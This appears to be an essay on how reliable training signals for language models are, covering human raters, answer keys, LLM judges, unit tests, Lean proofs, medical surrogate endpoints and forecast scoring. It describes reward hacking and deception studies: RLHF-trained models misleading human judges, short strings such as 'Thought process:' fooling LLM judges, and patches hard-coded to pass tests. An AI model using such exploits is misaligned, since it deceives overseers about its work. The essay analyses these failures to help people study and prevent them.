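People who rate language models' answers often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Suppose each comparison has a right choice, and each labeller finds it independently with probability p. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and 73% agreement implies that p is about 0.84. This estimate depends on the assumption of independence. If labellers share a bias towards confident prose, they will agree more often and may be right less often.

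Answer keys also contain errors, even though the people who write them usually have more time and expertise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects error rates from studies of standard data sets. In HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which covers individual steps of mathematical solutions. Annotation errors appeared in 62% of a sample of tasks that involve turning questions into database queries. One team tried to build a set of wrong labels from answers that a model had apparently got wrong, but 16.4% of these answers were correct. They had been marked wrong because the answer key was incomplete or the software failed to recognise equivalent answers.

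For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six sets of physics questions. Of the 308 errors they classified, they attributed 194 to the question or its answer key, 95 to the grading procedure and only 19 to the model. These proportions don't apply to all the questions, because in four of the sets the physicists checked only questions that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, where faulty keys are bound to be common. Even so, they had to exclude 86 (43%) of the 202 physics questions they used from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test, so at least that share of the sample was defective.

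A question can be defective even when the answer in the key isn't wrong. One question asked for an energy without specifying which of two conventions to use, and the conventions give values that differ by a factor of four. More careful calculation by experts could not have settled the answer, because someone still had to finish defining the quantity, as with the diameter of the drilled hole.

### When the expert is wrong

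*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with solutions by the specialists who contributed them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and software tools, solved 49. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but consultation with the specialists revealed subtle errors in the original solutions to these problems. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. A training signal based on the original solutions would have withheld reward from Astra's correct answers and rewarded a policy that reproduced the specialists' mistakes.

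One could conclude that the model is now the standard and that we should check the experts against it. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar reversal. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because children's scores generally agreed with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for what had distorted the teachers' judgement. Thermometers similarly replaced touch as the standard for judging temperature.

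But the physics case supports a weaker conclusion. Astra's answers gave the specialists a reason to re-examine their solutions, but they relied on a method of calculation that could expose a mistake on either side rather than deferring to Astra. They made this check only when Astra disagreed with them, so any mistake they shared with Astra could still be in the key. Some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

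Raters can't settle a disagreement about helpfulness by looking for a faulty step in a derivation. If two of them disagree about which letter of condolence is better, there may be no mistake to find.

### Disagreement as information

Engineers often resolve disagreement among raters by majority vote or by fitting a compromise score, as with the Bradley–Terry model. This makes sense if raters are trying to identify the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreements very often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied how much context raters saw, and concluded that much of the disagreement engineers dismiss as noise is not noise.

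Suppose 60% of choices favour a short answer and 40% a long one. This could be because every rater is torn and chooses the short answer six times in ten, or because 60% of raters always want short answers and 40% always want long ones. The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.4 in both cases, and two raters picked at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Designers can distinguish the cases by asking each rater twice. Torn raters will repeat their own choice only 52% of the time, while raters with settled tastes will nearly always repeat it. If tastes are settled, pooling the labels removes the information needed to serve both groups. A policy trained on the pooled score will then tend towards short answers for everyone and disappoint 40% of its users.

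When raters are asked what they like, their disagreement is part of what the labels should measure. If they are asked whether a proof is valid, however, somebody is wrong, and disagreement mainly suggests that the proof is hard to check or the question is ambiguous. A record of who disagreed is still useful in that case, because the majority can outvote the only rater who noticed a mistake.

### Judging the recipe and eating the cake

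In Silver and Sutton's cake example, an expert reads the recipe and a user eats the cake, and both supply human labels. The user's label has one fewer source of error because the user, unlike the expert, doesn't have to predict how the cake will taste.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's judgements of correctness. People typically had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. Training made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems.

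Asking people later, after they had lived with the answers, would probably have helped with the programs, since someone who uses a faulty program for a week may well see it fail. It's doubtful that it would have helped with the questions about passages. A reader persuaded of a wrong answer could be just as satisfied a week later, because nothing has happened to correct the belief. That later report would count as grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, but it would be no better as a measure of correctness.

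Reports of experience also depend on what people are asked to report. The well-being questionnaires ask people about their own lives, but asking how they evaluate their lives gives different results from asking how they feel. Someone who rates a headache at 4 out of 5 might mean its worst moment or the whole afternoon. Still, nobody is better placed than the sufferer to say how much it hurts, and for pain the report may come close to being the target itself. If the target is taste, the cake-eater's report should hold up better in training than the expert's verdict, because fewer other causes affect it. The expert with the recipe may be a better judge of the cake's effect on the eater's arteries.

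### Two models from the same labels

A reward model is a second measuring instrument between the rater and the reward. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) proposes measurement stability as a requirement for learned instruments. Engineers make many choices that aren't meant to change what a model measures, such as which sample of data to train on. A measurement is stable if models that differ only in such choices give about the same values for the same cases, under all conditions where the measured quantity keeps its meaning.

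In a case study, Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer temperature from air-quality data, using different but overlapping sets of sensors. On data from a later period, the models had similar average errors, their uncertainty estimates were about equally reliable, and adding noise to the inputs worsened their predictions to a similar degree. The difference between their outputs varied systematically with the true temperature, but an engineer who relied on these standard checks would have considered the models interchangeable.

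Two models can have the same average error and still make different predictions. Suppose one predicts temperatures a degree too high on hot days and a degree too low on cold days, and the other does the reverse. Both have a mean squared error of 1, but their predictions differ by two degrees every day.

Žliobaitė concludes that when such models disagree systematically, the measurement isn't well defined, and we can't conclude from the disagreement that one model is valid and the other invalid. This seems too strong for temperature, because the data set also contained recorded temperatures, which could show which model was further off on hot days. The conclusion fits reward models better. Two networks fitted to the same comparisons from different random starting points might each predict 75% of new choices, even if one gives more weight to confident wording and the other to length. Policies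 trained on them could write quite differently, and designers have no independent measurement of helpfulness to decide between them.

Developers can look for cases where human labels leave open what the reward measures by training several reward models and comparing their scores on answers that differ in one feature at a time. If the scores diverge, the labels haven't settled what the reward measures. The models may still share a mistake when their scores agree, because they all learned from the same raters. For example, if a rater chose an answer containing *la problema* over one with the correct Spanish, *el problema*, all the models may have learned to reward the error.

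## What does an automatic verifier certify?

To avoid depending on raters' tastes, developers can train models on tasks where a program checks the result. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier's output for each response, usually 1 or 0, is the reward. Flattering or persuasive writing doesn't affect a program that compares two numbers, so this signal seems to have few confounding factors.

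Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors, sort verifiers into three families. Answer checkers compare a final answer with a key. Execution-based checkers run the response, for instance by testing a program or checking a formal proof. Model-based judges are language models that decide whether a response is correct. Any verifier can accept a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative).

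### Matching an answer key

An answer checker finds the final answer in the model's text, rewrites it in a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference answer. If the reference answer is 1/3 and the model writes 12/36, the checker should accept it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a brittle checker may reject it.

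A pass from an automatic verifier shows that the extracted answer matches the answer key under the verifier's rules. To conclude that the model solved the problem, we also need to know that the rules match only equivalent answers and that the key is correct, and keys are often wrong. If the designers care about reasoning, we also need to know that the model didn't guess.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested checkers' rules by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection had to be a mistake, so no one needed to judge the answers. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of them. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

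Models don't write all these variants equally often, so Xin's figures aren't error rates for real responses. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured those rates on four mathematical data sets. More than 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers rejected 14% of the correct answers. That share was higher for stronger models, partly because they solved harder problems whose answers can take more forms.

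False positives are rarer, but Xin found some in a checker that accepts any number within one part in 10,000 of the key. That tolerance is sensible for a measured length, but if the question asks how many ways there are to seat some guests and the key is 10,000, the checker also accepts 10,001. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000, and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. Its average error rate on these answers was 16%, which doesn't reveal the threshold.

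Checking only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unexamined. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied models that explain why a security policy allows or blocks an action. A program could compute exactly which facts justified each decision. A verifier that checked only the decision had a 50.4% chance of ranking the worse of two explanations higher, about the same as a coin flip, because good and bad explanations both contained the right decision.

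### Asking another model

It is hard to write rules that treat "180 minutes" and "3 hours" as the same answer, so some developers give a language model the question, the answer key and the response, and ask whether the response is correct. A pass then establishes that a particular model answered yes to a particular prompt. To conclude that the response is correct, we also need evidence that the model answered yes because the response was correct.

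Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested language models used as judges with ten responses that contain no answer, including a blank space, a colon and the words "Thought process:". Qwen2.5-72B, a widely used open model, accepted them 67% of the time on average. On ordinary responses, the same model agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so testing it only on those would not have revealed the problem. The rates varied greatly between judges, and these were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

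When the question was left out of the prompt, so that the Qwen model saw only the response and the answer key, its acceptance of empty responses to grade-school problems fell from 88% to zero. This suggests that it hadn't simply been comparing the two when it could see the question. Zhao and colleagues also trained new judges on 20,000 extra examples of empty opening sentences, labelled as wrong, and these judges accepted almost none of the ten responses. That addresses one known confounding factor, but there may be others. Gupta and Joshi describe a different attempt to harden judges, after which a new search found phrases that fooled them between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

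Symbolic checkers and model judges tend to err in opposite directions, the first by rejecting correct answers and the second by accepting wrong ones. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict symbolic checker with a small language model on 400 responses and found 59 disagreements, all cases where the model accepted a response that the checker rejected. Some of these may be the checker's errors. When a stronger model, GPT-5.5, accepted responses that the checker had rejected, about 68% of them were correct answers the checker couldn't match or cases where the answer key was defective.

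### The index J

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that a verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. The index J combines them:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

Wrong responses earn an average reward equal to the false-positive rate, and correct ones earn 1 minus the false-negative rate. J is how much more correct responses earn on average than wrong ones. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a verifier whose output doesn't depend on the response has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong responses earn more on average than correct ones.

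Gupta and Joshi report rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so

J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896, or about 0.90.

A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so

J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502, or about 0.50.

The second verifier, a language model, accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, but many of the answers it rewards may still be wrong. If a model gets 200 of 1,000 hard problems right, the verifier accepts about 168 of the 200 correct answers and 269 of the 800 wrong ones, so 62% of the answers it rewards are wrong. If the model gets 800 right, that share falls to 9%, even though the verifier's error rates and J are the same.

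J also weights the two kinds of error equally, but developers may consider one worse. *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn from textbooks, uses a rule-based checker followed by a language model. The rules alone accepted only 30% of the answers that the two stages accepted together. If the rules accept no wrong answers, as *StudyBench* assumes, their J is about 0.30, well below that of the language-model verifier on MATH-500. *StudyBench* nevertheless uses only the rules as a training reward, because its designers would rather miss many correct answers than reward some wrong ones. It keeps the language model for scoring the leaderboard.

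That can be a reasonable choice, because J doesn't depend on which wrong answers the verifier accepts. A verifier that accepts a random third of wrong answers has the same J as one that accepts only the third that contain a certain phrase, if their false-negative rates are equal. The second verifier's error is systematic, and a learner that can produce the phrase can exploit it.

### Running the tests

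When the response is a program, a verifier can run it instead of comparing it with an answer key. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, gives a model a bug report from a real software project and then runs tests on the model's patch. A pass shows that the patched program behaved as the tests require on the tested inputs. To conclude that the bug is fixed, one must also assume that the program behaves properly on other inputs and that the tests check for the behavior requested in the bug report.

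*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the tests for 11 of 49 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%) accept a patch known to be wrong. The patches came from a language model asked to write bad patches that would pass. The paper originally counted 14 tasks, but on three of them the only "bad" patches that passed turned out to be the real fix. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites the earlier figure of 28.5%.

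The corrected figure depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as a wrong patch. A stronger model found passing patches that behaved differently from the real fix for 57.8% of the tasks when it had seen part of that fix, and for 32.0% when it hadn't. Some of these patches may still be acceptable, since a patch can differ from the real fix without being wrong. If we count only patches that differ on a case the bug report describes, the original attacker succeeded on 8.2% of tasks.

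Some of the patches were plainly wrong. One, for the web framework Django, set the required security values only for the exact file names that appear in the tests. Rajan also looked at what leading models submit when nobody asks them to cheat. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, a review by several models confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong. Rajan treats this as a lower bound, but it still suggests that tests permit far more wrong patches than these models usually write.

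Unit tests can reject correct patches as well as accept bad ones, so adding more tests can introduce new errors. When a language model wrote tests to block the bad patches, 61.9% of the tests that produced a verdict rejected the real fix. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions.

### What Lean certifies

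Tests check a program's behaviour in only some cases, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case. Lean is a programming language in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. A relatively small program called the kernel does the checking and accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from what came before.

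Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, explain that a pass establishes only that the proof proves the *formal statement*, not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. A pass doesn't establish even that much if the surrounding software never sends the proof to the kernel. In older versions of Lean, a bug allowed one command to report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem, and at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. A proof can also add its own axioms, which can make anything provable, so a careful checker lists the axioms that the proof uses. The kernel itself can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions one and recommends extra tests before trusting Lean code written by AI.

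A more persistent problem is that a formal statement can look right but mean something else. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The rule (a − b) + b = a is then false, because (2 − 3) + 3 gives 3, not 2. Lean also defines division by zero as zero. On paper, no number x satisfies 1/x = 0, but in Lean x = 0 does. A model asked to find such a number could be rewarded for answering 0, which is wrong in ordinary mathematics.

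Sometimes a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, and then any conclusion follows. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerned the shortest period of a repeating sequence. Its formal version assumed that the sequence did not repeat with any shorter period, including zero. But every sequence repeats with period zero, since shifting it by zero places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could satisfy the assumption, so a model could prove the formal statement without doing any combinatorics.

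Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for such mistakes on 13 published versions of five formal mathematics benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with mechanical proof of a defect. Dividing either number by 10,000 would not give an error rate. Most findings are warnings about things like unguarded division, which may be harmless. The same problem can also appear in several versions, and half of the proven defects are improper axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench.

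Some defects lower scores and others raise them. Two AI provers had solved none of 20 problems with proven defects. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the problems, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In training, every attempt at an impossible problem gets a reward of 0, so Group Relative Policy Optimization has no differences in reward to learn from. When a statement is weaker than intended, a prover is rewarded for proving something too easy.

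Automatic checks can't tell whether a statement matches a mathematician's intention. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to look for mismatches in 92 problems. GPT-5.2, an older model, found 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct, so a person still had to review them.

### Reading the statement

The unit distance problem shows how people can check the match for an important theorem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a constant greater than 0.

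A formal statement could easily lose that last condition by allowing a different δ for each n. Two equilateral triangles that share a side have 4 corners and 5 unit distances, and 5 is about 4^1.16, so δ = 0.16 works for n = 4. Larger pieces of the same triangular grid work for larger n. A student could prove this version, and Lean would accept the proof, but it would have no bearing on Erdős's conjecture.

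Reservoir, an index of Lean software, describes how a separate project checked the disproof. A short file states the theorem using only definitions from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. A tool called comparator replays the full proof through the kernel and confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement from Lean's standard axioms. A mathematician who wants to know whether Lean has checked the right theorem can therefore read the short file and ignore the proof. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof itself, so readers could compare the file with a well-understood result.

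Using only Mathlib's definitions also helps, because many other theorems depend on them. If the library defined distance incorrectly, some well-known theorems about distance would probably be impossible to prove, and someone would notice. This is the kind of coherence Chang and van Fraassen describe. For new definitions, a reader can test simple cases, such as whether the two triangles give a count of 5. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) recommends tests like this in its instructions for AI auditors.

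Skipping this step can leave people believing that Lean has checked more than it has. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to a passage of the Xena post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 results have code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is one of the paper's corollaries. The post adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

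A formal proof can also settle the main question without covering related results. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. One exception refutes the conjecture, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. The six accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many exceptions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that this result is broader than the theorem Lean checked.

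### Are verifiers the best-grounded signals?

Arunkumar and colleagues write that "in mathematics and code the verifier is exact." This overstates how exact answer checkers and unit tests are, given the off-by-one answers and the Django patch. It is close to true of Lean's kernel, if the question is whether a formal statement follows from certain axioms. A proof's length and how confidently it is written don't affect the verdict, and anyone with a computer can repeat the check. A sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which came with Lean code. The kernel wouldn't have accepted a proof that depended on that error.

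Verifiers are also unusually easy to test. Xin could add a full stop to a correct answer and be certain that it was still correct, so a verifier that rejected the new version would be making a mistake. Developers can't check human labels of helpfulness this way, because they would first have to agree on the right label. Nobody can be certain, for example, that a reworded letter of condolence is still equally kind.

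The mathematician Benjamin Friedman is more reserved in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority and wouldn't claim to know a result without studying it. That seems right about understanding, but it is a weaker reason to doubt the verification, because other people can rerun the check and read the formal statement, which can be quite short. According to noze, one earlier OpenAI release listed twelve formal statements, which anyone checking the translation could read instead of 249 pages.

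An automatic verifier's advantages depend on someone being able to write down in advance what counts as success. For a theorem, this may take a page, though mathematicians may want more than a valid proof. Nobody knows how to do it for "make this program easier to maintain", and a developer who substitutes a set of tests has chosen a proxy.

Even where a precise statement is possible, someone can write the wrong one, and the rewards won't show it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that developers cannot, in general, detect wrongly accepted responses from what they observe during training, so they need audits. A formal version of Erdős's problem 124 contained the kind of mistake an audit would look for. It was weaker than Erdős had intended, and Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved it. The proof was valid, but its triviality exposed the mistake,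 which Ammanamanchi and colleagues note had gone undetected until then.

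## Do real outcomes escape proxy status?

A hospital can count how many patients survive under a treatment plan even if it can't write the specification of a good plan that a verifier would need. These outcome data easily pass Silver and Sutton's tests for a grounded reward. But medical researchers, who have judged actions by their outcomes for much longer than machine-learning engineers have, know several ways an accurate record of what happened can mislead.

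### Surrogate endpoints

Patients usually care a great deal about survival, but a trial that counts deaths may need thousands of people and several years. Researchers therefore often measure a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate known to predict clinical benefit. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains that the agency can also grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict that benefit.

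Such predictions often go unconfirmed. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites a study of US cancer-drug approvals from 2008 to 2012, 67% of which relied on a surrogate. After about four and a half years on the market, 86% of the drugs approved on a surrogate either had an unknown effect on survival or had failed to improve it.

A surrogate can predict death very well and still not show which treatment prevents it. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition. A surrogate is valid for comparing certain treatments if testing whether they differ on the surrogate is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. Prentice turned this into two main conditions:

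λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S) and λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t).

Here λ is the death rate at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. If the surrogate is blood pressure, the first condition means that patients with the same history of blood pressure die at the same rate whichever drug they take. It fails if a drug affects survival other than through blood pressure. The second condition means that blood pressure carries some information about the risk of death.

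Because x appears in the first condition, no surrogate is valid for every treatment. For example, Prentice suggests that blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare cholesterol drugs.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Checking them for a new drug requires mortality data for that drug, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, agencies now give the most weight to trials that measured both the surrogate and the target, and check whether a treatment's effect on one correlates with its effect on the other. They still have to assume that the new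 drug resembles the drugs tested in those trials.

### The CAST trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would save lives.

The investigators recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first gave every patient encainide, flecainide or moricizine. By March 1989, the drugs had suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%), and the investigators had randomly assigned these 1,727 to the active drug or a placebo. The comparison therefore included only people in whom treatment had already improved the surrogate.

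The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). Heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

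Prentice's first condition must have failed here. If the risk of death had depended only on a patient's premature beats and had risen with them, the patients on the drugs should have died less often. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the case to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome.

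CAST's result also applies to a limited range of cases. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the result for the patients in the trial but argues that doctors have wrongly applied it to people with quite different heart conditions.

A learner rewarded for reducing premature beats would have learned to prescribe these drugs, while one rewarded for survival could have learned to avoid them. This is a strong argument for using the outcome people care about whenever they can wait for it.

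### An outcome is not an effect

The 63 deaths were evidence against the drugs only because the investigators also had a placebo group. Without it, nobody could have said whether 8.3% was a high or low death rate for such patients.

For a single patient, let Y(1) be the outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. The effect of the treatment is

Y(1) − Y(0),

but the patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so a doctor can observe only one of the two. Random assignment gets round this for averages, because it makes the groups alike apart from chance. In CAST the average effect was to raise the death rate by about 4.8 percentage points. The records still can't show which of the 63 would have lived on a placebo.

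A reward based on the outcomes of treated patients can lead a learner to pass over the patients it could help most. Suppose a hospital has 100 doses of a drug, 100 mildly ill patients and 100 severely ill patients.

| Patients | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Severely ill | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

If the learner gets a reward of 1 for each treated patient who recovers, it gets 95 by giving the doses to the mildly ill and only 60 by giving them to the severely ill. But when untreated patients are counted too, the first choice leads to 115 recoveries (95 treated and 20 untreated) and the second to 150 (60 treated and 90 untreated). Every rewarded recovery is real, but the learner gets more reward for treating people who would mostly have recovered anyway, and 35 fewer patients recover as a result.

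Rewarding the learner for all 200 patients would fix this example. The totals of 115 and 150 differ only because of the drug, so the learner doesn't need to know its effect on any individual. But it does need to see the results of both choices, and each group of patients shows the result of only one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a message sent to one department, where the outcome shows whether that department was right but not which other department would have been.

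Group Relative Policy Optimization avoids the difficulty on mathematics problems by having the model answer the same question several times, but nobody can treat the same patient repeatedly from the same starting point. A learner that sometimes chooses at random between treatments for similar patients can estimate average effects, as CAST did. Learning from existing hospital records is harder, because doctors chose the treatments for reasons that also affect who recovers.

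### The patients with asthma

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a well-known case of this kind. In 1995 Rich Caruana, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, was on a team that developed algorithms to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Caruana trained a neural network on records of which patients had died. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, the network assigned the higher risk to the one who had died about 86% of the time.

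A second algorithm, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The doctors explained that they often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them.

Suppose patients with asthma are treated in intensive care and 5% of them die, but 20% would have died on an ordinary ward. Other patients are treated on an ordinary ward, and 10% of them die. The death records show 5% and 10%, so a model that fits them perfectly will rank patients with asthma as the safer group, and a hospital that relied on it might send them home. To decide whom to admit, doctors need to compare the two groups' death rates on an ordinary ward, which are 20% and 10%.

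Tal calls this target specification bias, a mismatch between the target as decision makers define it and the quantity that the labels represent. The doctors wanted to know who would die if everybody received the same care, but the labels accurately recorded who died under the care they actually received. More records from the same hospital wouldn't have exposed the problem, because its doctors would have kept giving patients with asthma extra care.

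Under the causal definition of a proxy, deaths under actual care are a proxy for the risk that doctors want to know, because deaths also depend on the quality of care. Tal prefers to reserve "proxy" for cases in which the label and the target are different kinds of property, such as the cost of care and the severity of illness. In those cases, designers can deal with a poor proxy by choosing a better label. They can't do the same for deaths under actual care, because no record exists of how patients would have fared under care they never received.

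Tal's remedy comes from metrology. Physicists estimate how far their caesium clocks depart from the undisturbed atom that defines the second, for instance by varying the density of the atoms and predicting the frequency at zero density. They then include the uncertainty of that prediction in the clock's stated uncertainty. Developers of a medical model could likewise specify the hypothetical conditions they care about, such as equal treatment for all pneumonia patients, and test hypotheses about how actual care differs from those conditions. They would then report the model's accuracy relative to the hypothetical target, with a margin of uncertainty, instead of how often it matches the labels.

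Clinicians would have to help choose the conditions. Tal points out that it makes little sense to ask what diagnosis a child with asthma would have received as an adult.

This seems right about what the target is, but hospitals have weaker means of estimating it than physicists do. A physicist can change the density of the atoms, but, as Tal accepts, a hospital can't withhold special care from people with asthma to see how many die. It could compare them with patients whose asthma the doctors didn't know about, but those patients may have had milder asthma. Any margin of uncertainty would depend on assumptions that are hard to test, much as the estimates for oceans of 100 million years ago do.

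### Health costs and health needs

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported a different failure in *Science*. US health systems were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex medical needs. Its risk score was a prediction of how much each patient's care would cost. Costs are real outcomes, and hospitals record them carefully. But hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

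The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a label that combined costs with measures of health. In their tests, the new label reduced bias by 84%, measured as the excess of chronic illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients. This is the kind of repair Tal has in mind for a poor stand-in. The new label doesn't remove target specification bias, because a record of chronic illnesses includes only diagnosed ones, and people with less access to care get fewer diagnoses.

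### Training on resolved forecasts

Forecasting avoids much of this trouble. When a model estimates how likely a parliament is to pass a bill by Friday, the vote is almost exactly what the designers want it to predict, and the forecast rarely influences the vote. Since 2025 several teams have trained language models on such outcomes.

Most of them use the Brier score. If a model gives an event probability p, its reward is

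−(p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance is 70%. A forecast of 0.7 loses 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 1 loses nothing or 1, for an average of 0.30. Rules under which the honest probability always has the best expected score are called strictly proper. The logarithmic score, which rewards the model with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is another.

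Training can favor overconfident forecasts even when the scoring rule is proper. Suppose the true chance of an event is 80% and the model makes two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, the 0.9 forecast scores 0.04 above the pair's average, and if it doesn't, 0.16 below. These differences cancel on average (0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.16 = 0), because the two forecasts are equally far from the true chance. But Group Relative Policy Optimization also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the pair's scores, which turns +0.04 into +1 and −0.16 into −1. The overconfident forecast now gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so training makes it more likely.

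Turtel, Franklin and colleagues observed this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). After standard training, 39.3% of a model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% when they left out the division. In *AlphaBet* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues prove that the division can also distort forecasts with more than two possible results, sometimes making them underconfident.

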